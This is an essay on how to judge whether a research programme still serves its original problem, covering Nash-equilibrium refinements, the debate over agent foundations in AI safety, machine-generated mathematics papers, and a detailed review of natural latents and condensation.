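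None of the refinements settles which side two drivers will choose when they meet on a narrow road. Both can keep left or both can keep right, and each equilibrium satisfies all of the refinements, because a driver who is almost sure that the other will keep left should keep left too. The early refinements were good at removing absurd equilibria, and economists still use them every day. But economists also wanted to know which equilibrium people would reach, and many theorists turned to models of learning and evolution to find out.

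### Signs that a reader can check

Selten's problem came from firms and their threats, while Mertens's came from Gul's game. A judge can look for this change by taking a programme's twenty latest papers and noting where each paper's question first came up. If nearly all the questions came from earlier papers in the series, that is a bad sign. It can mislead, though, because a healthy theory raises internal questions too. The completeness of the do-calculus was an internal question, but the answer can save an epidemiologist from searching for a method that doesn't exist.

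Another check is whether any result could change a decision. If Selten had been wrong about empty threats, a competition authority would have to take an incumbent's threats more seriously. Probably no one outside game theory would act differently if Mertens's stable sets had lacked one of their properties.

The motivating question also tends to disappear from the introductions, which a judge can see by comparing papers written ten years apart. This sign is the easiest to hide, because an author can open with a motivation that has no effect on the rest of the paper. AI safety papers, for example, often open with the dangers of advanced AI. The judge should ask whether the definitions would have been any different without that opening.

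If a research programme keeps its original problem, it can be clearly shown to have failed. Von Neumann recounts how David Hilbert hoped to prove, by methods that even his critics accepted, that ordinary mathematics never leads to a contradiction. After about a decade, Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system can't establish its own consistency, and von Neumann concluded that Hilbert's plan was "essentially hopeless". Nobody could refute the refinement programme like this, because its members had not agreed on what would count as failure.

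### The dispute over agent foundations

Agent foundations is a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of agency for the sake of AI safety. In 2025 Alex Altair, who works on it, wrote that he could hardly think of an experiment that would bear on his research, and that being asked about experiments felt like being asked why he hadn't soldered a prototype. One reason he gave is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as an experiment. The other is that he thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it. He compares this to computability theory, which people could work out without testing machines once they had the right concepts.

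A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that theorists need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. Humans are available to study, as are AI models that behave somewhat like agents and are easy to test. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. The commenter also suspected that computation is an exception, since people have failed to find a neat formal version of most ideas that make intuitive sense.

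Altair answered that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and would look for applications as soon as he had a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Someone else compared the field to string theory, whose objects are also out of experimental reach. One participant had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's universal distribution without further training. He said that they apparently do, though he called the connection very loose.

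Another reply corrected Altair's claim that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Turing's 1936 paper addressed Hilbert's question about a general method for logic. Turing needed no experiments because his question came from someone else, and a bad definition of "method" could have failed to answer it. Agent foundations could also do without experiments if it had questions like that.

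In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth, who works in agent theory, says he would prefer researchers to name particular confusions that matter for safety. One is what it would mean to have a powerful learning algorithm whose knowledge people can read. Another is what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He thinks the title phrase is partly a badge of membership, and people use it to argue for delaying AI until researchers have done certain mathematics. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, given what statistics, economics and learning theory already offer. He expects agency to be like biological life, with some general principles and a great many mechanisms.

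One reply was that the phrase refers to flaws in expected utility theory, which suggest that a better theory can be found, much as physicists were confused about space and time before Einstein. Wyeth thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of limited ones. Neither side can currently prove the other wrong, but Wyeth's questions have a practical advantage because an engineer could tell whether someone had answered them.

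Another critic, who had studied French philosophy, compared the field with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed his ideas about desire in graphs and algebraic symbols. The critic thought some writers on agent foundations argue through a series of metaphors, then add mathematics that makes the result look more exact than it is. The example given was an attempt to turn the everyday idea of a personal boundary into an approximate Markov blanket. Readers objected that the critic was accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much, and listed technical work that didn't fit the description. A field can have both faults, since a careful proof can follow a careless definition, but one example doesn't show how common this is. More tellingly, one reader who agreed with the critic asked why, if the theories are about all agents, hardly anyone has checked whether a modern language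 model uses logical induction or one of the proposed decision theories.

One argument, made in June 2026, is that agent theory doesn't need more empirical grounding, whether or not agency supports a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, as computation does. If it does, the theory needs no empirical grounding, just as building computers doesn't improve computability theory. If it doesn't, there is no such field, and researchers should study whatever is left once the confusion has gone. The argument may be right about the finished theory, but it doesn't help people find out which case they are in. Euclid's geometry is self-contained too, yet it took observation to learn that it doesn't exactly describe physical space. A funder needs to know whether a proposed theory describes the systems that people are building, and evidence about those systems helps to answer that.

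*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post its author describes as under major revision, complains that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel any closer. The author adds that nobody has a principled refutation either, and people simply fail and give up. Kant argued that there are only three concepts of God, and that none has enough content to support a proof of God's existence. The author suggests listing the levels of abstraction at which one could define agency and checking each in the same way. Completing the list would be very hard, but finding either a refutation or a neglected level would be progress.

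MIRI, long the field's main institution, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, so its decision is not an admission that the research had lost its problem. A programme can still have its problem and be a poor choice for an organisation that expects to run out of time.

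### When proofs become cheap

A long list of theorems used to be some evidence that a programme was alive, because proofs took skilled people a long time. It is now much weaker evidence. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put the cost of the computation behind solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each, though people also helped to prepare the manuscripts.

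On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems and released what it judged significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* noted.

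Machines can check proofs as well as write them, so errors are not the main difficulty. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But Lean checks a formal statement, and somebody still has to confirm that it matches the paper's claim. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes paper does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The gap between formal statement and claim is usually wider in agent theory, because the claims use words like "goal" that have no agreed formal version.

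When machines can prove theorems easily, it also becomes easy to extend a programme that has lost its problem. Someone could take four refinements of Nash equilibrium and fifty classes of games, and ask a machine whether every game in each class has an equilibrium of each kind. That would produce two hundred correct theorems without making it any easier to predict what the two drivers will do. Infobae reported that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suggested that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a judge has even more reason to ask who wanted each answer.

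The number of attempts matters too. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. It makes sense to ask for the failed attempts behind a formalism as well, because forty theorems about a definition of agency can look more impressive than they are if the failures go unreported.

Machines that make proofs easier to find could also help people judge a research programme. They can look for a proof that a theorem about agents also holds for the twitching robot, a proof that two definitions are equivalent, or a small game in which a new refinement fails. Few people had the patience to do this for other people's definitions. Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers in 2016 to estimate how difficult results were, but difficulty will probably become a poor measure of a result's worth.

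### Mathematics that paid off late

Von Neumann himself gave the usual reply to warnings like his. Mathematicians had developed differential geometry and group theory without any application in mind, and both turned out to be very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century. Apollonius wrote his treatise on conic sections around 200 BC, and Kepler used the ellipse for the orbit of Mars in 1609. In the discussion of Altair's essay, a defender listed ideas that came from thinking rather than measuring, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines.

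His critic answered that people remember the abstract ideas that became useful and forget the rest. The defender accepted this but pointed out that most experiments are also discarded, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. This is a fair argument for supporting some abstract work, but not for supporting any particular programme. It is also weaker for agent foundations than for pure mathematics. Group theory was already valuable to mathematicians for their own problems before physicists used it. Researchers in agent foundations offer their theory as a help with AI safety, so a use in some other subject a century later would not fulfil that promise.

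Lakatos thought that people may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing, and that funders may equally reasonably refuse to pay for it. For example, in 1815 William Prout proposed that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight is about 35.5, and for most of a century Prout's supporters could offer little but excuses for the discrepancy. Then physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one, which explains the average of 35.5.

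Prout's supporters had no deadline, but a theory meant to make AI systems safe has to be ready before those systems arrive. That favours putting most researchers on questions whose answers engineers could use soon. Wyeth wants most researchers to work on such questions, but he thinks some should still work on the general confusion about agency.

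## Natural latents: every check applied to an open case

Some researchers in agent foundations, like engineers, want to know whether an AI system's concepts will match people's. John Wentworth expects that they largely will. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, summarizes his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that complicated things have short summaries that keep the information needed for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on these summaries. The concept "tree" might be one. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. If AI systems narrow down meanings in the same way, people have some chance of finding human concepts inside those systems.

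In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses the natural abstraction hypothesis as part of a plan for understanding agency. If "agent" and "optimizer" are natural abstractions, an exact account of what makes a concept natural could help people find their True Names. He and David Lorell now propose natural latents as that account.

### Mediation and redundancy

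A latent variable is a quantity that appears in a model but that nobody observes directly, such as temperature in a model of a gas made of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide a system into parts X₁, X₂ and so on, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines Λ.

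Temperature comes close to being a natural latent. You can estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any fair-sized chunk of it, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a distant one.

A smaller example meets both conditions exactly. Let B, N₁ and N₂ be independent tosses of a fair coin, with X₁ = (B, N₁) and X₂ = (B, N₂). B is a natural latent because each part contains it and, given B, only the independent tosses N₁ and N₂ remain. A latent that is always 0 doesn't mediate, because the parts still share B. X₁ does mediate, because once it is given it is fixed and can't vary with X₂, but it fails the other condition because X₂ doesn't determine N₁.

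Now suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, each of which mediates. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. She could calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two calculations are independent too. But they always give the same answer, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Λ_B fixes Λ_A.
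2. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since both mediate. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that the second half works only because Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. If she knows something about how he thinks, she may need less.

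The theorem also has an approximate form. Let ε_med be the information that the parts still share given one latent Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that any single part leaves about another latent Λ′. For two parts,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since they are independent once it is known. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which side that was.

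The winning side isn't a natural latent, though. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winner accounts for only about 0.9 of them. Sorting the first batch's share of heads into eight equal bands leaves only about 1.2 bits unexplained. But a result near the edge of a band is hard to place, so the second batch leaves about 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the band. A theorist choosing a latent for the coin should therefore compromise between explaining the shared information and keeping the latent easy to infer from either batch.

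A reader of an earlier explainer, also called *Natural Latents*, raised the charge of intuition-fitting, worrying that the approach starts from the conviction that dogs are things and works backwards, whereas thermodynamics started from a puzzle about heat. The 2025 theorem answers this worry well because it derives both conditions from a requirement that mentions no examples, namely translation between two minds that make the same predictions. Natural latents do better than most definitions in agent theory on the check for stating requirements first.

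### When no single part reveals the latent

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let X₃ be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third.

No natural latent exists here. X₁ and X₂ would each have to determine it, and since they are independent, it could only be a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the three bits, because together they contain two bits of information instead of three.

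A weaker version of redundancy requires only that the latent can be determined after dropping any one part. The whole triple (X₁, X₂, X₃) then qualifies, because any two bits determine it and fixing it leaves nothing to vary. No other latent qualifies, because any two of the four possible triples differ in exactly two bits, and if they shared a latent value, those bits would still be related given that value.

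Weak redundancy also preserves the agreement between Alice and Bob, at least in the exact case. Given Bob's latent, the parts are independent, so one can get from any possible combination of values to any other by changing one part at a time. Alice's latent stays the same at each step because the unchanged parts determine it.

| Parts | Latent | Does any one part reveal it? | Do all but one reveal it? |
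|---|---|---|---|
| Two records that share the bit B | B | Yes | Yes |
| Distant chunks of a gas | Temperature | Nearly | Nearly |
| 1,000 rolls of a loaded die | The die's bias | No | Nearly |
| Three bits related by XOR | The whole triple | No | Yes |
| Three objects on a floor | The number three | No | No |

Neither version matches the intuition in every case. The strong one excludes the die's bias, which is a clear example of a shared concept. The weak one includes the XOR triple, which is a complete record of the system and not a summary of it. Wentworth and Lorell keep the strong version and handle the die by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains that strong redundancy over many parts is "way more than we need", and that two or three parts are enough to make latents match.

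A reader of Wentworth's earlier work raised the case of the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are three things, but you can't tell that there are three from only one or two of them. One can reply that the parts should be several photographs of the floor, each showing all three objects. This works, but as with the die, someone who already knows the concept has chosen the parts to suit it.

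### What the definition excludes

An exact natural latent between two parts exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that fact. Most pairs of variables fail this, so the exact definition isn't trivially satisfied. For example, if two thermometers each show "warm" or "cold" and agree 80% of the time, every combination of readings is possible. The readings therefore share no such fact except a constant, yet they aren't independent.

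Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial latents always satisfy the approximate definition of a natural latent, with some error. One is a constant, whose only error is the information that the parts share. The other is a copy of one part, whose only error is the uncertainty left about that part once the other is known. So an approximate natural latent always exists, with an error no larger than the smaller of these.

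For the two thermometers, if "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, the constant has an error of only 0.28 bits. If they agreed 99% of the time, a copy would have an error of 0.08 bits. For two fair bits, the better of these trivial latents never has an error above half a bit. A claim that a system has a natural latent "to within 0.3 bits" may therefore mean nothing. In Carol's case the trivial latents have errors of about 3.9 bits or more, while the eight bands have errors of 1.2 and 0.35 bits, so we learn something about the coin from the bands.

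Harwood and Jeremy Gillen also searched numerically for the best latents in a family of distributions ranging from perfect correlation to none. Among latents that the parts almost exactly determine, the best one stayed close to the trivial bound, switching from a copy to a constant as the correlation weakened. Under the definition, those systems contain nothing worth calling a concept, which seems right. The definition passes the emptiness check as long as anyone who reports an approximate natural latent also reports how well a copy and a constant would have done.

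### Conjectures that failed

Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's programme in 2023, before natural latents had their present form. The programme's best-established result was then the telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before. Far enough down the chain, whatever information about the start survives is passed on almost perfectly. The reviewers wrote out full proofs of this theorem and of a second one about systems with short summaries. Wentworth had hoped the second would show that natural abstractions always lead to a simple family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. He told the reviewers that his proof of this was wrong and that he now thought the claim itself 80% likely to be false.

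The reviewers objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas the concepts people use are finite. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. They also doubted an earlier statement that the core theory was 80% complete. Wentworth accepted the point about limits, admitted that he had made one claim too strongly in his excitement, and later wrote that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers the objection about limits by giving explicit approximation errors for finite systems.

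Another conjecture, that minds making nearly the same predictions have nearly the same latents, turned out to be false, as the theory's inventors reported. Suppose two printers are idle on most days but occasionally both print the same random string of 1,000 bits. Alice thinks this happens on one day in a thousand, and Bob on one in a million. By the usual measure, their predictions for a given day differ by less than 0.01 bits. For Bob, a constant is an excellent natural latent, with an error of about 0.001 bits. For Alice, the printed string is a natural latent, and it contains about one bit per day on average, none of which Bob's constant contains. This is a serious limit on the main theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, because no two real minds agree exactly. It may matter less for things that happen often.

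The longest struggle was over the definition. An earlier, "stochastic" version required only that, given one part, the other part adds no information about the latent, so a latent could include irrelevant noise. In the first example, B together with an unrelated coin toss would qualify, and two people's natural latents could then differ by any amount of noise. The 2025 "deterministic" version rules out such noise by requiring the parts to determine the latent. The forum version of *Natural Latents* calls an earlier paper based on the stochastic version "mediocre" because every result in it needed an awkward caveat.

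This change was a good repair because it wasn't a response to a particular counterexample. But a coin's bias is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell needed to show that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists with a similar error. In April 2025 they offered a prize for settling this, in *$500 Bounty Problem*. One participant proposed recording only whether the bias is above or below a half, which fails for the same reason as Carol's winning side. In August, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

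In October, Gillen and Harwood showed that a step in it was false. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, acknowledged the mistake and proved a replacement for that step using a different measure of error. This did not repair the whole proof, and a new one appeared only in August 2026. One reader of the new proof argued that its bound has to apply to the sum of the errors. No such bound holds if the deterministic latent must also mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, because a stochastic latent can be a random choice between two deterministic ones.

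The main theorem's short proof does not use the false step. The programme has a mixed but honest record on this check. Several conjectures have failed, and outsiders found one of the errors within two months, as should happen in a healthy programme.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, reaches similar conclusions from a question about storage. It concerns how to organize a record so that someone who needs only part of it can look up as little as possible, whereas Shannon's theory concerns how to record everything in as little space as possible. *Condensation and Relevance* compares a record organized this way to a library with a card catalogue.

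A model in Eisenstat's theory has a latent for each group of parts, holding what that group has in common. Reconstructing some of the parts requires every latent that contributes to any of them. The total information in those latents is the score for the selected parts, and it can't be lower than the information in the parts themselves. The condensation is perfect if every selection of parts reaches that minimum. In the first example, B is the latent for the pair, N₁ is the latent for X₁, and N₂ is the latent for X₂. The scores are two bits for X₁, two for X₂ and three for both, which are the lowest possible.

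Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations match, in the sense that each latent, taken together with those for larger groups that include its own, determines its counterpart and vice versa. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) proves the connection with Wentworth and Lorell's theory:

- Any natural latent gives a condensation, with at most double the error.
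- Any condensation gives a natural latent for every selection of parts, but only with weak redundancy.
- It gives a strong one if the selected parts share nothing in smaller groups.

The agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of the agreement between two condensations. Condensation, the more general theory, can also describe layers. Suppose 36 points on a map fall into four clusters, and the clusters fall into two groups. The four cluster centres can't all be inferred from any single point, so together they can't form a natural latent of the 36 points. A condensation can have one latent for each cluster and another for each group.

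The XOR bits have no perfect condensation. One can store X₁ for the pair X₁ and X₃, store X₂ for the pair X₂ and X₃, and calculate X₃ from both. Every score is then perfect except the one for X₃ alone, which is two bits instead of one. X₁ or X₂ could be the calculated bit instead, so people could organize the system in three ways, with no reason to prefer any of them.

This agreement is some evidence of a sharp concept behind the definitions, but weaker evidence than the agreement about computability, because both theories use Shannon's entropy and came from a small community whose members read one another. Eisenstat's paper notes the resemblance. Better evidence comes from physics. Wojciech Zurek and others explain that large objects look the same to everyone because many separate pieces of the environment carry copies of the same information about them. This idea is close to redundancy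 and has quite different origins, but nobody seems to have proved the two equivalent.

### One answer, once the parts are fixed

For a given division into parts, an exact natural latent is unique except for relabelling, but changing the division can change the latent. Grouping the XOR bits as (X₁, X₂) and X₃ makes X₃ a natural latent, because both groups determine it. If the groups are (X₁, X₃) and X₂, the natural latent is X₂, which is independent of X₃.

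Lang, Chan and Jenner gave a more physical example. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near the left end of a tube or both near the right, with small random errors in position. If the parts are the two positions, each one reveals which end the particles are near. If one instead describes them by their midpoint and the gap between them, as physicists often do, the two parts share no information. Wentworth answered that influences in our universe are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into parts, and that mixing distant places into one variable is unreasonable. The reviewers weren't convinced, since a midpoint is a reasonable variable. Locality probably settles the choice of parts in many cases, such as chunks of gas, but it doesn't obviously help with a language or an economy.

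The uniqueness theorem identifies information that minds should share, but not how they divide it into concepts, because it allows relabelling. For example, any patch of a turning gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, so the natural latent is the pair. The product and quotient of speed and temperature together carry exactly the same information, so they qualify equally well, but people have concepts of speed and temperature and none of the product. Condensation doesn't help here either, because it merges latents that belong to the same group of parts.

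### Uses, and tests on trained networks

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work full time on the subject. People who aren't paid to defend it have also taken it up. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof of the theorem that underlies the main result, and Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, lists several explainers of Eisenstat's paper before adding his own. But these readers are studying the theory rather than applying it to problems they already had, so there is little disinterested reuse to report so far.

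The programme was meant to test whether AI systems share human concepts. In 2023, about two years after Wentworth announced the project, the reviewers found no major experiments. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, that he was aiming for right answers rather than work that was easy to defend, and that it was hard to know whether one was measuring the right thing. The 2025 paper reports no experiments on networks and relies on others' evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations.

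That evidence is mixed. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that certain simplified networks, trained with different sizes and on different data, end up with the same representations up to a rotation. But they find at least six ways the result can break down. In another study from 2023, networks with the same architecture learned the same mathematical task in different ways. Even where networks do converge, most of them learn from text and photographs that people made, so they may be converging on a human view of the world rather than the only sensible one.

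The hypothesis is also hard to refute as stated, because it concerns "most" minds. One reader complained that any failure to share a concept could be dismissed because the claim covers only most minds. Until somebody specifies which systems count, defenders can exclude each exception, a move Lakatos called monster-barring.

The theorem also falls short of what engineers want from it, because scrambled data causes the same trouble here as it does for mutual information. If Bob stores Alice's natural latent only in a form that is infeasible to unscramble, his latent determines hers, as the theorem requires, but nobody could translate it. The reviewers raised this in 2023, and Wentworth agreed that it was the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem still concerns only how much information a latent contains, so it guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it. A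 version based on usable information might solve this problem.

An experiment wouldn't have to wait for that. One could take an artificial world whose natural latents are known, train several networks with different sizes and initial weights to predict one part of it from the other, and check whether a simple probe can read the latent from each network's internal state. The comparison should include the trivial latents, and quantities the theory can't separate, such as the gear's speed and temperature. If the networks consistently represented speed and temperature separately, that would support the hypothesis and show that the present definition leaves out part of the reason.
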